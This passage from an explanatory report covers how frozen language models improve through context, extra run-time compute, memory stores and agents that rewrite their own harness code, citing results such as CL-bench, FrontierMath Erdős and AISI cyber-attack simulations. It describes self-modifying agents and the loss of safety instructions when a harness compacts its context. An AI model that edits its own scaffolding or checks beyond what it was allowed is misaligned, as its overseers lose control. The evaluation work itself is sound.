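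These objections count against a general claim that in-context learning is gradient descent, but they don't apply to the equation of Dherin and colleagues, which describes whatever output a model gives, in whatever order the examples come. Shen and colleagues tested mainly one model on four classification tasks, could not search every part of the network for a hidden learner, and called the question open. No accepted theory therefore predicts how much a given frozen model can learn from a given context, so people have to test it.

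### How much a model can learn from its context

An early large test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with almost no presence on the web. Machine Translation from One Book placed a linguist's 500-page grammar of Kalamang in a model's context, along with a word list and some translated sentences, and tested the model's translations to and from English. The results suggested that a frozen model could use a grammar book to learn to translate a new language.

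In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested which parts of the book helped with translation. They separated its translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model with a context window of a million tokens. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its characters and words matched a reference translation.

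| Material in the context | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences from the book, a word list and 400 further sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, the word list and the 400 further sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

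Gemini did learn from its context, since its scores roughly tripled. But most of the gain came from the translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of the book's text. In the last two rows, adding the explanations raised the score by three points in one direction and lowered it by half a point in the other, with almost four times as many tokens. When the examples included word-by-word grammatical notes, the rest of the book added only 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang. The explanations alone scored far higher than an empty context, though for translation into Kalamang they scored only a few points above the 18.9 from plain word-for-word substitution.

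Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences. It came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole grammar book when translating into Kalamang. For this task, then, a frozen general model with the material in its context did about as well as a specialised model whose weights had changed. (The test itself was small, with 100 sentences, and the original benchmark had used only 50 in each direction.)

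Researchers still use the Kalamang test. *SIEVE* (2026) gives models a version of the material with about 50,000 tokens, and omits sample questions from its text to keep them out of future training data. Leakage is a problem for any test of this kind, because once the grammar, or text derived from it, is in the pretraining data, a good score no longer shows that the model learned from its context.

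More recent tests avoid this by using invented material. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. Some contexts describe the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real facts or draw on obscure and very recent documents. In the 1,899 tasks, a model must, for example, decide a case under the invented law or find the rule behind a set of measurements. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so pretraining could not have supplied the answers.

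With the context in place, ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. All ten date from 2025, and stronger models have come out since. Nearly all of their correct answers relied on what they had learned from the context, with their weights unchanged.

The scoring is strict, and the low totals do not reflect some partial learning. An answer counts only if it meets all of the task's criteria, which number 16.6 on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92 per cent of them would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. In one published failure, a user asks for a drone delivery and demands a command that does not exist in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the command, but its alternative plan left out a compulsory airspace request described in the same manual, and it met two of the four criteria.

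Models did worst when they had to work out a rule from data, averaging 11.8 per cent on experiments and simulations, and did better when the context stated the rules. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55 per cent involved overlooking something in the context and 62 per cent involved misapplying it (many involved both). More reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. The newer GPT-5.2 scored lower, at 18.1 per cent.

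The failures occur even when the model has nearly all the information it needs. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced some 17,500 of the items that CL-bench answers must contain back to their source. The task or its context supplied 95.5 per cent of them, and only 0.4 per cent were impossible to derive (for the rest, the excerpt was too short to judge). Twelve methods for organising or processing the context gained little over giving the model all of it. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends the testing to charts, maps and scanned pages, and separates tasks that require finding a piece of evidence from tasks that require applying new information or learning a new body of knowledge. This distinction matters for forecasting because better search tools could help a frozen model find evidence but might do little to help it learn a new body of knowledge.

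### Which limits come from fixed weights

A context has a maximum length. Llama 3.1-8B, which Aycock and colleagues also tested, can take 128,000 tokens, too few for the whole Kalamang book, which fit easily in Gemini 1.5 Flash's context. This limit comes from the model's design and from the computation and memory needed to run it. Standard attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons and doubles the memory needed for cached activations. Recurrent networks have no such limit, but they lose detail because they must compress everything they have read into a fixed number of activations (48 units in Wang's bandit networks). Any real machine has finite storage, with or without training, and fixed weights do not determine how much of it a context can use.

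Models also use long contexts less well than short ones. Dou and colleagues found that solve rates on CL-bench fell as the input grew longer, in every model for which they report the trend. Longer contexts may also describe harder material, so length may not be the only cause. Still, in the cases they read through, models lost track of relevant details more often as the context grew. This weakness too comes from present designs and training methods, and developers can reduce it in the next model. A frozen model keeps it, but users can work around it by choosing shorter and better material.

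A network with fixed weights cannot store what it learns in them, so what it has learned can be lost when the context is cleared. Whether it is lost altogether depends on the software. Wang and colleagues cleared their networks' activations after every episode because the experiment required it, but a company can save the context for later instances or let a system keep notes between sessions.

Freezing the weights also freezes the learning procedure. No update will make the frozen GPT-5.1 better at finding rules in data, or teach one of Wang's networks to handle levers unlike those it trained on. Instructions in the context about how to learn can loosen this restriction. A sufficiently capable language model can follow a method written after its training ended, just as a processor can run a new program without any change to its circuits. How much this helps depends on how reliably the model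 follows what it reads, and the CL-bench failures suggest that models of 2025 were often unreliable at this.

Learning from context makes a frozen model harder to test. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to predict how a model will behave after a long context. A developer can test a model on thousands of short prompts and freeze the weights that passed. If users later fill its context with hundreds of pages of new material, those tests may be a poor guide to its behavior.

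## How more computation at run time raises what a frozen model can do

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, so people can make a frozen model compute more by having it write more. It can work longer on one attempt, writing out its reasoning, running programs and correcting mistakes. It can also make many separate attempts, from which a person or a program picks one.

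### Many attempts at one problem

If a frozen model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success, worked out earlier for ten attempts at 20 per cent each, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2 per cent and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With 35 attempts, the chance is about even.

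People rarely know p for a particular problem, only an average over many problems, and putting that average into the formula gives too high a result. A model that scores 2 per cent on a test may have a 2 per cent chance at every problem. Or it may have a 4 per cent chance at half of them and none at the rest, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 49 per cent. If it always solves the same 2 per cent of problems and never any others, extra attempts add nothing. Attempts by a frozen model come from the same weights and usually the same prompt, so they share the same gaps in knowledge, and a failed attempt suggests that the next will probably fail too.

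In a small example from *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight. If the model had had the same one-in-eight chance on every problem, the two runs together would have solved about eleven.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, an open model from DeepSeek raised its coverage from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The best system of the time solved 43 per cent in a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o, for less than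 a third of the price. All these models are now obsolete, but additional attempts can still raise coverage in the same way.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a curve of the form

coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. The two SWE-bench figures give a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. The curve then predicts 27 per cent for five attempts, close to the 29.6 per cent they measured. It also predicts 39 per cent for 25 attempts and 70 per cent for 2,500, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before (17 points, then 14).

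Extra attempts did not help some models. On a set of competitive programming problems, the share that Google's small Gemma-2B solved rose from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent with 10,000 attempts, but all eight Pythia models still solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

### Picking out the right answer

Coverage is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct attempt. When Meta's Llama-3-8B attempted competition mathematics problems, its coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer without an answer key, by taking the most common answer, the one that a separately trained model scored highest, or a combination of the two. Over the same range, the best accuracy they achieved rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Majority voting cannot select a correct answer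 that turns up once in a thousand attempts, because common mistakes outnumber it.

Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers, on an easier set of problems, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90 per cent. A good checker would therefore have had sound reasoning to look for, but nobody had an easy way to tell these solutions from the wrong ones.

Software and formal proofs are easier to check, since a program can run the code or verify each step of the proof. Automatic tests also make mistakes. On 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming problems, they rejected solutions that the benchmark listed as correct. No such test exists for a legal opinion or a business plan, so a thousand drafts may be worth little more than the first few.

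### Longer thinking in place of a larger model

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how far computation at run time can replace computation in training. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on competition mathematics. In one method, the model revised its answer several times. In another, a second network scored the steps of partial solutions and the software pursued the promising ones. Revision helped most on easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts often worked best on harder ones. Choosing the method according to each question's difficulty could match the results of plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation.

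To compare this with training, one needs an exchange rate. Training a model with N parameters on D_train tokens takes about 6 × N × D_train operations, and generating D_run tokens with it takes about 2 × N × D_run. A model M times larger multiplies both amounts by M. If the small model gets the same total instead, it can multiply its run-time computation by

M + 3 × (M − 1) × D_train / D_run

Snell and colleagues compared a small model, given extra computation on each question, with a model about 14 times larger. If a model generates 0.16 tokens in use for every token of training, the small model can use about 258 times its normal computation on each question and still match the larger model's total for training and use. If it generates 22 tokens for every training token, the small model can use only about 16 times its normal computation. The small model generally did better on easy and medium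 questions, or where use was light. The larger model did better on hard questions and under heavy use, and extra computation hardly helped the small model on the hardest questions.

Longer thinking helped mainly on problems the model could sometimes solve without it. That finding still applies to someone with a frozen model, even though the training money is already spent and the larger model isn't available.

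The models in this experiment were not entirely frozen either, because Snell and colleagues first fine-tuned them to revise and to check. They did this because prompting alone did not produce useful revisions. The ability to use extra computation came partly from training, so freezing a model also freezes that ability.

Later work found larger effects. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 competition problems when a second network, which scored its work, helped guide its search. The paper also stresses that the best method depends on the model, the scoring network and the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared methods on eight open models. No method was best in every case, but for each type of model the best achievable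 result rose with the computation budget.

### Scores at several token budgets

Most published scores are measured at a single compute budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured scores across the whole range of budgets for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their harness compacted long contexts so that a run could continue for millions of tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The scores for longer runs therefore partly reflect repeated attempts.

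| Benchmark | Usual budget and larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | One long run | Any of ten shorter runs, same total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
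| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

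The last column counts a success if any of ten runs was right, so, like coverage, it ignores the difficulty of picking the right answer, which a patient given ten different medical answers would still face. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse when the budget was split across runs, presumably because each shorter run ended too early. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it did not.

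The strongest effects were in cybersecurity. AISI measures the length of tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, counted as the working time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out, with the budget held at 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, new models would take about a year to match the sixfold increase that this model gained from 20 times the tokens, with its weights unchanged.

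AISI kept the low limit partly because, without it, models succeeded so often on its shorter tasks that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. Its longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer who tested a model with 10 million tokens and then froze it would have recorded a failure, but a user who gave the same model more tokens might later have seen it succeed.

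### Open problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős tests whether extra computation can produce new mathematical results. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a leading journal. The model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so correct answers can be identified automatically. It has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

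Each model got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Astra solved five problems across all its attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
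| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra found a construction in which the largest number falls below any such fraction.

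All the attempts cost over $220,000, of which less than $5,000 went on successful ones. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that 56 of the other problems had two to five attempts each, 172 in total, all of which failed. About 7 per cent of attempts succeeded on the problems tried more than once. If every attempt had had a 7 per cent chance, Astra would have solved about a dozen problems at least once, and six successes out of six on one problem would have been almost impossible. The successes clustered because the chance of success per attempt was near one for some problems and near zero for most.

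An accident in the main run shows how a score depends on its budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch tracked spending at a cheaper model's rates, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a $450 limit, the same run would have scored three out of 68.

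By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, and The Next Web reported that an unreleased model wrote those proofs. Astra therefore failed on some problems that a model with different weights, a larger budget or both could solve.

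### What fixed weights can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token, however long the question is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results in complexity theory place a transformer that answers at once in the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

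One example is the problem of finding which of five numbered cups ends up first after a long list of swaps. Most theorists believe that no circuit of constant depth can solve this for lists of every length. A transformer can solve it as a person would, by writing down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand short steps, each well within the network's depth.

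In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such written steps add. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The tokens that the transformer writes record the machine's state and what the machine writes on its tape, and the transformer adds up the machine's earlier movements to find its place on the tape.

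These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but a particular frozen model may not have them, and its context has a maximum length. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans addressed both problems for one existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM. He connected it to an external memory, using simple software to copy text from the memory into the prompt and write the model's output back. He then devised prompts that made the model carry out the steps of a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program stored in its memory. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, so he had to check at most 30 cases. With enough memory and time, this frozen model could run any computer program.

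The proof shows very little about what the model can achieve by itself. A 30-line table could replace the language model in this construction. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, and someone would also have to write the program. A home computer from the 1980s is universal in the same sense, apart from its limited memory, but it proves theorems only if someone has programmed it to. Blind search could not replace the programmer, because there are more than 10⁶⁰ possible programs only 200 bits long.

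Brown and colleagues similarly point out that if a model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, unlimited attempts will eventually solve every problem that has a written solution. But if the chance of success on each attempt is one in a trillion, the model needs about 700 billion attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. Long computations also need reliable steps. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never corrects itself, completes a thousand steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 tries. In practice, the problems a frozen model can solve depend on how much probability its training has put on useful steps and how well it detects its errors.

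### Diminishing returns

AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, moving from 40 to 70 per cent takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written about what inference scaling means for AI governance, emphasises the cost of those tokens, which grows exponentially even though progress looks steady on a chart with a logarithmic axis.

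The returns can also fall below that line. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rates their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Keeping the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because when ten attempts compete against one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. The agents kept improving throughout, but at the largest token counts every system gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase on the pooled results. Further work on the same attempt added less there than fresh attempts would have.

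One cause is repetition. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model submitted three equivalent answers in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31 per cent of runs ended this way even though the software had reported to the model that its answers were wrong, and only 0.3 per cent ran out of tokens. A larger token budget would not have helped the runs that ended in repetition unless something else made the model try a new approach.

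In tests on two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 per cent, with no plateau. Where results do stop improving as the budget grows, the cause may also be a poor harness or the wrong way of dividing up the budget. Newer models usually gain more from large budgets than older ones, though this doesn't help a model whose training has stopped.

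Falling token prices help a frozen model. If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points, and the price of a token halves at regular intervals, the score that a fixed budget buys rises by the same amount in each interval. Some tasks need only one success. Astra's solution to Problem 126 cost $154 to $249, and now that the proof has been checked, nobody has to pay for it again. Diminishing returns make it expensive to raise an average score, but they do less to prevent a rare, valuable or dangerous result that someone can recognise and copy.

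### Whether computation raises capability or reveals it

In the notation C(θ, h, b; T), a frozen model in an unchanged harness has a fixed curve of scores against budgets. A test at a higher budget measures a different point on this curve without changing the curve. If capability means performance at a stated budget, extra computation therefore doesn't raise it. For example, Astra's chance of solving problem 1 for $300 is the same whether or not someone else spends $1,384.

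The system achieves more with a larger budget. The weights made it possible to find the disproof of problem 1, but finding it took 27 hours of computation in the cheaper attempt, so it would be odd to say that the disproof was already in the weights. A company that says its frozen model cannot do something should therefore state the budget at which the model failed.

A pause in training may even raise b, because chips that were busy with training can run the existing model instead.

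## How notes, tools and a better harness add to a frozen model

Extra computation on one task doesn't prepare a frozen model for the next. Astra can spend 27 hours on a conjecture, but its next session starts from the same weights with an empty context. For that work to help later, the harness has to save something from the attempt, such as a note about a mistake or a program that worked, and show it to the model when a similar task comes up.

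### From one attempt to the next

Systems that learn this way go round a loop:

1. The model attempts a task, such as a bank customer's request to replace a lost card.
2. Feedback arrives from outside the model. The customer complains, a test fails, or an employee corrects the result.
3. The harness calls the model again with the transcript and the feedback, and the model writes a short lesson.
4. The harness stores the lesson in a file or database.
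5. When a later request resembles the old one, a search finds the lesson and the harness copies it into the new context.

The last step relies on in-context learning, and none of the steps changes the model's weights. Voyager (2023), an early system of this kind, used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft. It saved working programs in a library and reused them in later tasks.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, express the behaviour of such a system in one formula:

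π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c), summed over all entries c in the memory M

Here π is the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. The search picks entry c with probability μ, and p is the frozen model's probability of taking action a with that entry in its context. Changing the memory changes π even though the function p stays fixed.

Suppose a model handles lost cards correctly 10 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent with the right lesson in its context. If the store holds that lesson and the search finds it 80 per cent of the time, the system succeeds in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58 per cent of cases. If the search finds it only 30 per cent of the time, the rate drops to 28 per cent. This assumes that irrelevant lessons do no harm, but they often do.

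In the notation C(θ, h, b; T), the memory is part of the harness h, which here changes through ordinary use, without an engineer.

### Learning on the job at a simulated bank

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much such a memory adds when the model lacks the knowledge it needs in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory service they tested. They used 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a public test of AI agents. Another model, GPT-5.2, plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database. A program judges success on all but one task by checking the final state of the database.

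The agent attempted every task four times, trying each one once before repeating any. In the baseline, it could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. In the other conditions, it also had a memory that started empty. One version of the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, while another also received the correct list of actions after each failure. The agent then wrote its lesson as a rule for what to do in a particular situation.

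| Model | Memory | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude's lessons, read-only | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
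| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's lessons, read-only | 31.4% | 46 |

Corrections raised Mistral's success rate to 2.6 times the baseline, and verdicts alone raised it to 1.6 times. These averages include the first attempts, made before the store held anything about the task. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, 18 on the second, 16 on the third and 23 on the fourth, while the baseline solved about six on each attempt.

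The baseline failed all four attempts at 84 of the 97 tasks. Mistral solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and five with verdicts. The count slightly overstates the benefit of memory, because the 84 are the tasks the baseline happened to fail, and a second baseline run would probably have solved a few of them by luck. But luck can hardly explain 22, since the baseline solved only 13 of all 97 tasks in four attempts.

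Each task came up four times, and the corrections listed the right actions, so the store could have been just an answer sheet. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the model still has to recognise the situation. They also point out that a different model could use the lessons. But one of their observations suggests that the lessons were narrow. The last tasks in the first round had access to lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet first-round success was about the same as the baseline's. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. The system got better at situations that recur, but the experiment did not test whether it would get better at new kinds of task.

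The feedback was also better than a real bank could expect. It came from the benchmark's own answer key, so it was never late, missing or wrong. Each condition ran only once.

To test whether lessons transfer, Tablan and colleagues locked both models' stores of lessons and let each model read the other's. Mistral with Claude's lessons did better than Claude without any, although Claude's store already contained lessons about the test tasks. The fairest comparison uses tasks that the model reading the lessons had never solved alone but the model that wrote them had. On these, the success rate rose from zero to about 31 per cent whichever model was reading, but only seven tasks qualified when Claude read Mistral's lessons.

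### Lessons that reach the wrong task

Memento-Skills, a system by Zhou and colleagues, stores skills as folders, each with written instructions and sometimes helper programs. After a failure, the model works out which skill contributed most to it and rewrites that skill or writes a new one. The system keeps the change only if the revised skill passes an automatic test. Memento-Skills was tested on questions it had not practised on.

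The system started with five basic skills and had 235 after practising on 788 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It then answered 38.7 per cent of 342 new questions correctly, compared with 17.9 per cent for the same system without skill rewriting. The exam covers eight subjects, and a skill refined on one biology question often worked on another.

GAIA is a set of varied questions that call for web browsing and other tools. On 65 new GAIA questions, the system scored 66.0 per cent against 52.3 per cent, a difference of about nine questions. The system never used most of the skills it had refined in practice, because the new questions did not resemble the old ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from reusing those skills.

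Matching tasks to skills is itself hard. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small separate model to do it, and its top choice was suitable 58 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for keyword search. The language model stayed frozen, but a rule against all training would have prohibited fine-tuning the small model.

A lesson can hurt performance when it is applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found this in a test of program repair. The problems came in nine families, such as boundary errors and ordering errors, and the frozen model Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote lessons of up to 360 characters. In the first set of eight runs, the system accepted one lesson per run, about boundary errors. The lesson raised the score on boundary problems by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by 0.46 in a family called "missing"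 and by 0.23 in one called "rotation". In six of the eight runs, it made the system worse overall.

Cheng and colleagues then gave the same lessons only to boundary problems and changed nothing else. The average score was 0.816, compared with 0.713 when every problem received the lessons and 0.775 with no lessons. In 27 further runs, where the system could collect a lesson for each family, separate lessons again scored higher (0.848) than shared lessons (0.785) or no lessons (0.793).

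In these runs, labels told the system which family each problem belonged to, but real tasks seldom come with them. When a trained classifier had to guess the family, the average fell to 0.810. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately supplied the wrong lesson, the final test score was 0.686, below the 0.764 the model reached with its original instruction.

The gains from lessons also seemed to have a limit. The system accepted 63 lessons across the 27 runs, but never a second one for the same family, even though families that already had a lesson came up again 17 times. With a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 0.914 with separate lessons and 0.909 without any, a difference too small to rule out chance.

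### Bad lessons that persist

A mistake usually affects only the conversation it occurs in, but once saved to a shared store, it can affect every later instance that retrieves it, including instances of other models. Tablan and colleagues guarded against this by letting the agent save lessons only after receiving feedback. If an attempt failed and the agent received no correction, it could record what to avoid but not its guess at what was right.

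Cheng and colleagues work out when accepting new lessons pays. Suppose a proposed lesson is good with probability π (here just a number, not the policy in the formula above). Good lessons gain G on average and bad ones lose L. If a test accepts good lessons with probability α and bad ones with probability β, the system improves on average only when

π × α × G > (1 − π) × β × L

Suppose 60 per cent of proposed lessons are good and add 2 points each, while the rest are bad and lose 4 points each. Accepting all of them gains an average of 1.2 points per proposal and loses 1.6, so the system gets worse. If a test passes 80 per cent of the good lessons and 25 per cent of the bad ones, accepting only those that pass gains 0.96 points per proposal and loses 0.4, so the system improves. More tests help only if they catch mistakes that the existing ones miss.

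In the first eight runs, when Cheng and colleagues applied every proposed lesson to all problems, about half of the updates lowered the next score. When the model judged its own proposals, about half of the lessons it accepted were still harmful. But strict testing also rejects good lessons. When each family of problems had its own lesson, a looser test let through 11 harmful updates out of 287 and still led to a higher average score than the strict test.

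Notes can also lose information when software shortens them. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 per cent of the facts in a context and silently dropped some constraints on behaviour. If a safety instruction exists only in the context, a harness that summarises the context can delete it.

### Skills that a model writes for itself

Written instructions can help a frozen model a great deal. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 practical tasks, with and without curated skills. These skills described how to handle a type of problem but did not contain the answers. They raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. GLM 5.1 passed 58.4 per cent of tasks with skills, while GPT-5.5, in the same harness, passed 51.5 per cent without them.

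Li and colleagues also had three of the systems write their own skills before attempting the tasks. All three scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the model never opened the skills it had written. Writing them also took effort away from the task, and some contained errors stated as fact. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, an earlier edition of the benchmark found an average loss of only 1.3 points, so the size of the harm depends on the systems and the set-up.

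Tests in finance gave similar results. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, while self-written ones raised it only to 0.371, a gain that could be chance. The curated skills helped most where they contained tested programs for the calculations. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), self-written skills rarely improved accuracy even though agents loaded them in 97.7 per cent of episodes (leaving out one weak model), so failure to find the skills can't explain the result.

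Feedback probably explains why these findings differ from the gains at the simulated bank, where the model also wrote its own lessons. In *SkillsBench*, the model wrote its skills before attempting the task, so it could only write down what it already knew or wrongly believed. At the bank, it wrote its lessons just after learning that it had failed, and often what it should have done. A frozen system can keep improving through its notes only as long as something outside the weights, such as a test, a customer or an experiment, supplies new information.

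A growing library also needs upkeep. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites evidence that large skill libraries can fail because agents select the wrong skill. Li and colleagues found that skills with at most three parts worked better than exhaustive ones. In *SkillOS* (2026), a separate model manages the library for a frozen model. The success rate on a set of simulated household tasks was 61.2 per cent with this system, compared with 55.7 per cent with the best rival memory system.

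### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A model that can program can also change the software around it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this. They named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so they tested each change on programming problems instead.

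The process starts with one agent, a frozen language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its test score.

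After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38 per cent on the 50 problems used in the search, but picking the best of many agents on a small test favours lucky ones, so the 30.7 per cent from the full benchmark is more reliable. Luck may have inflated the SWE-bench result too, although the leading agents there ran on up to 200 problems.

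Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The agents gained the ability to view part of a file and to replace a single passage without rewriting the rest. They also began making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from extra computation.

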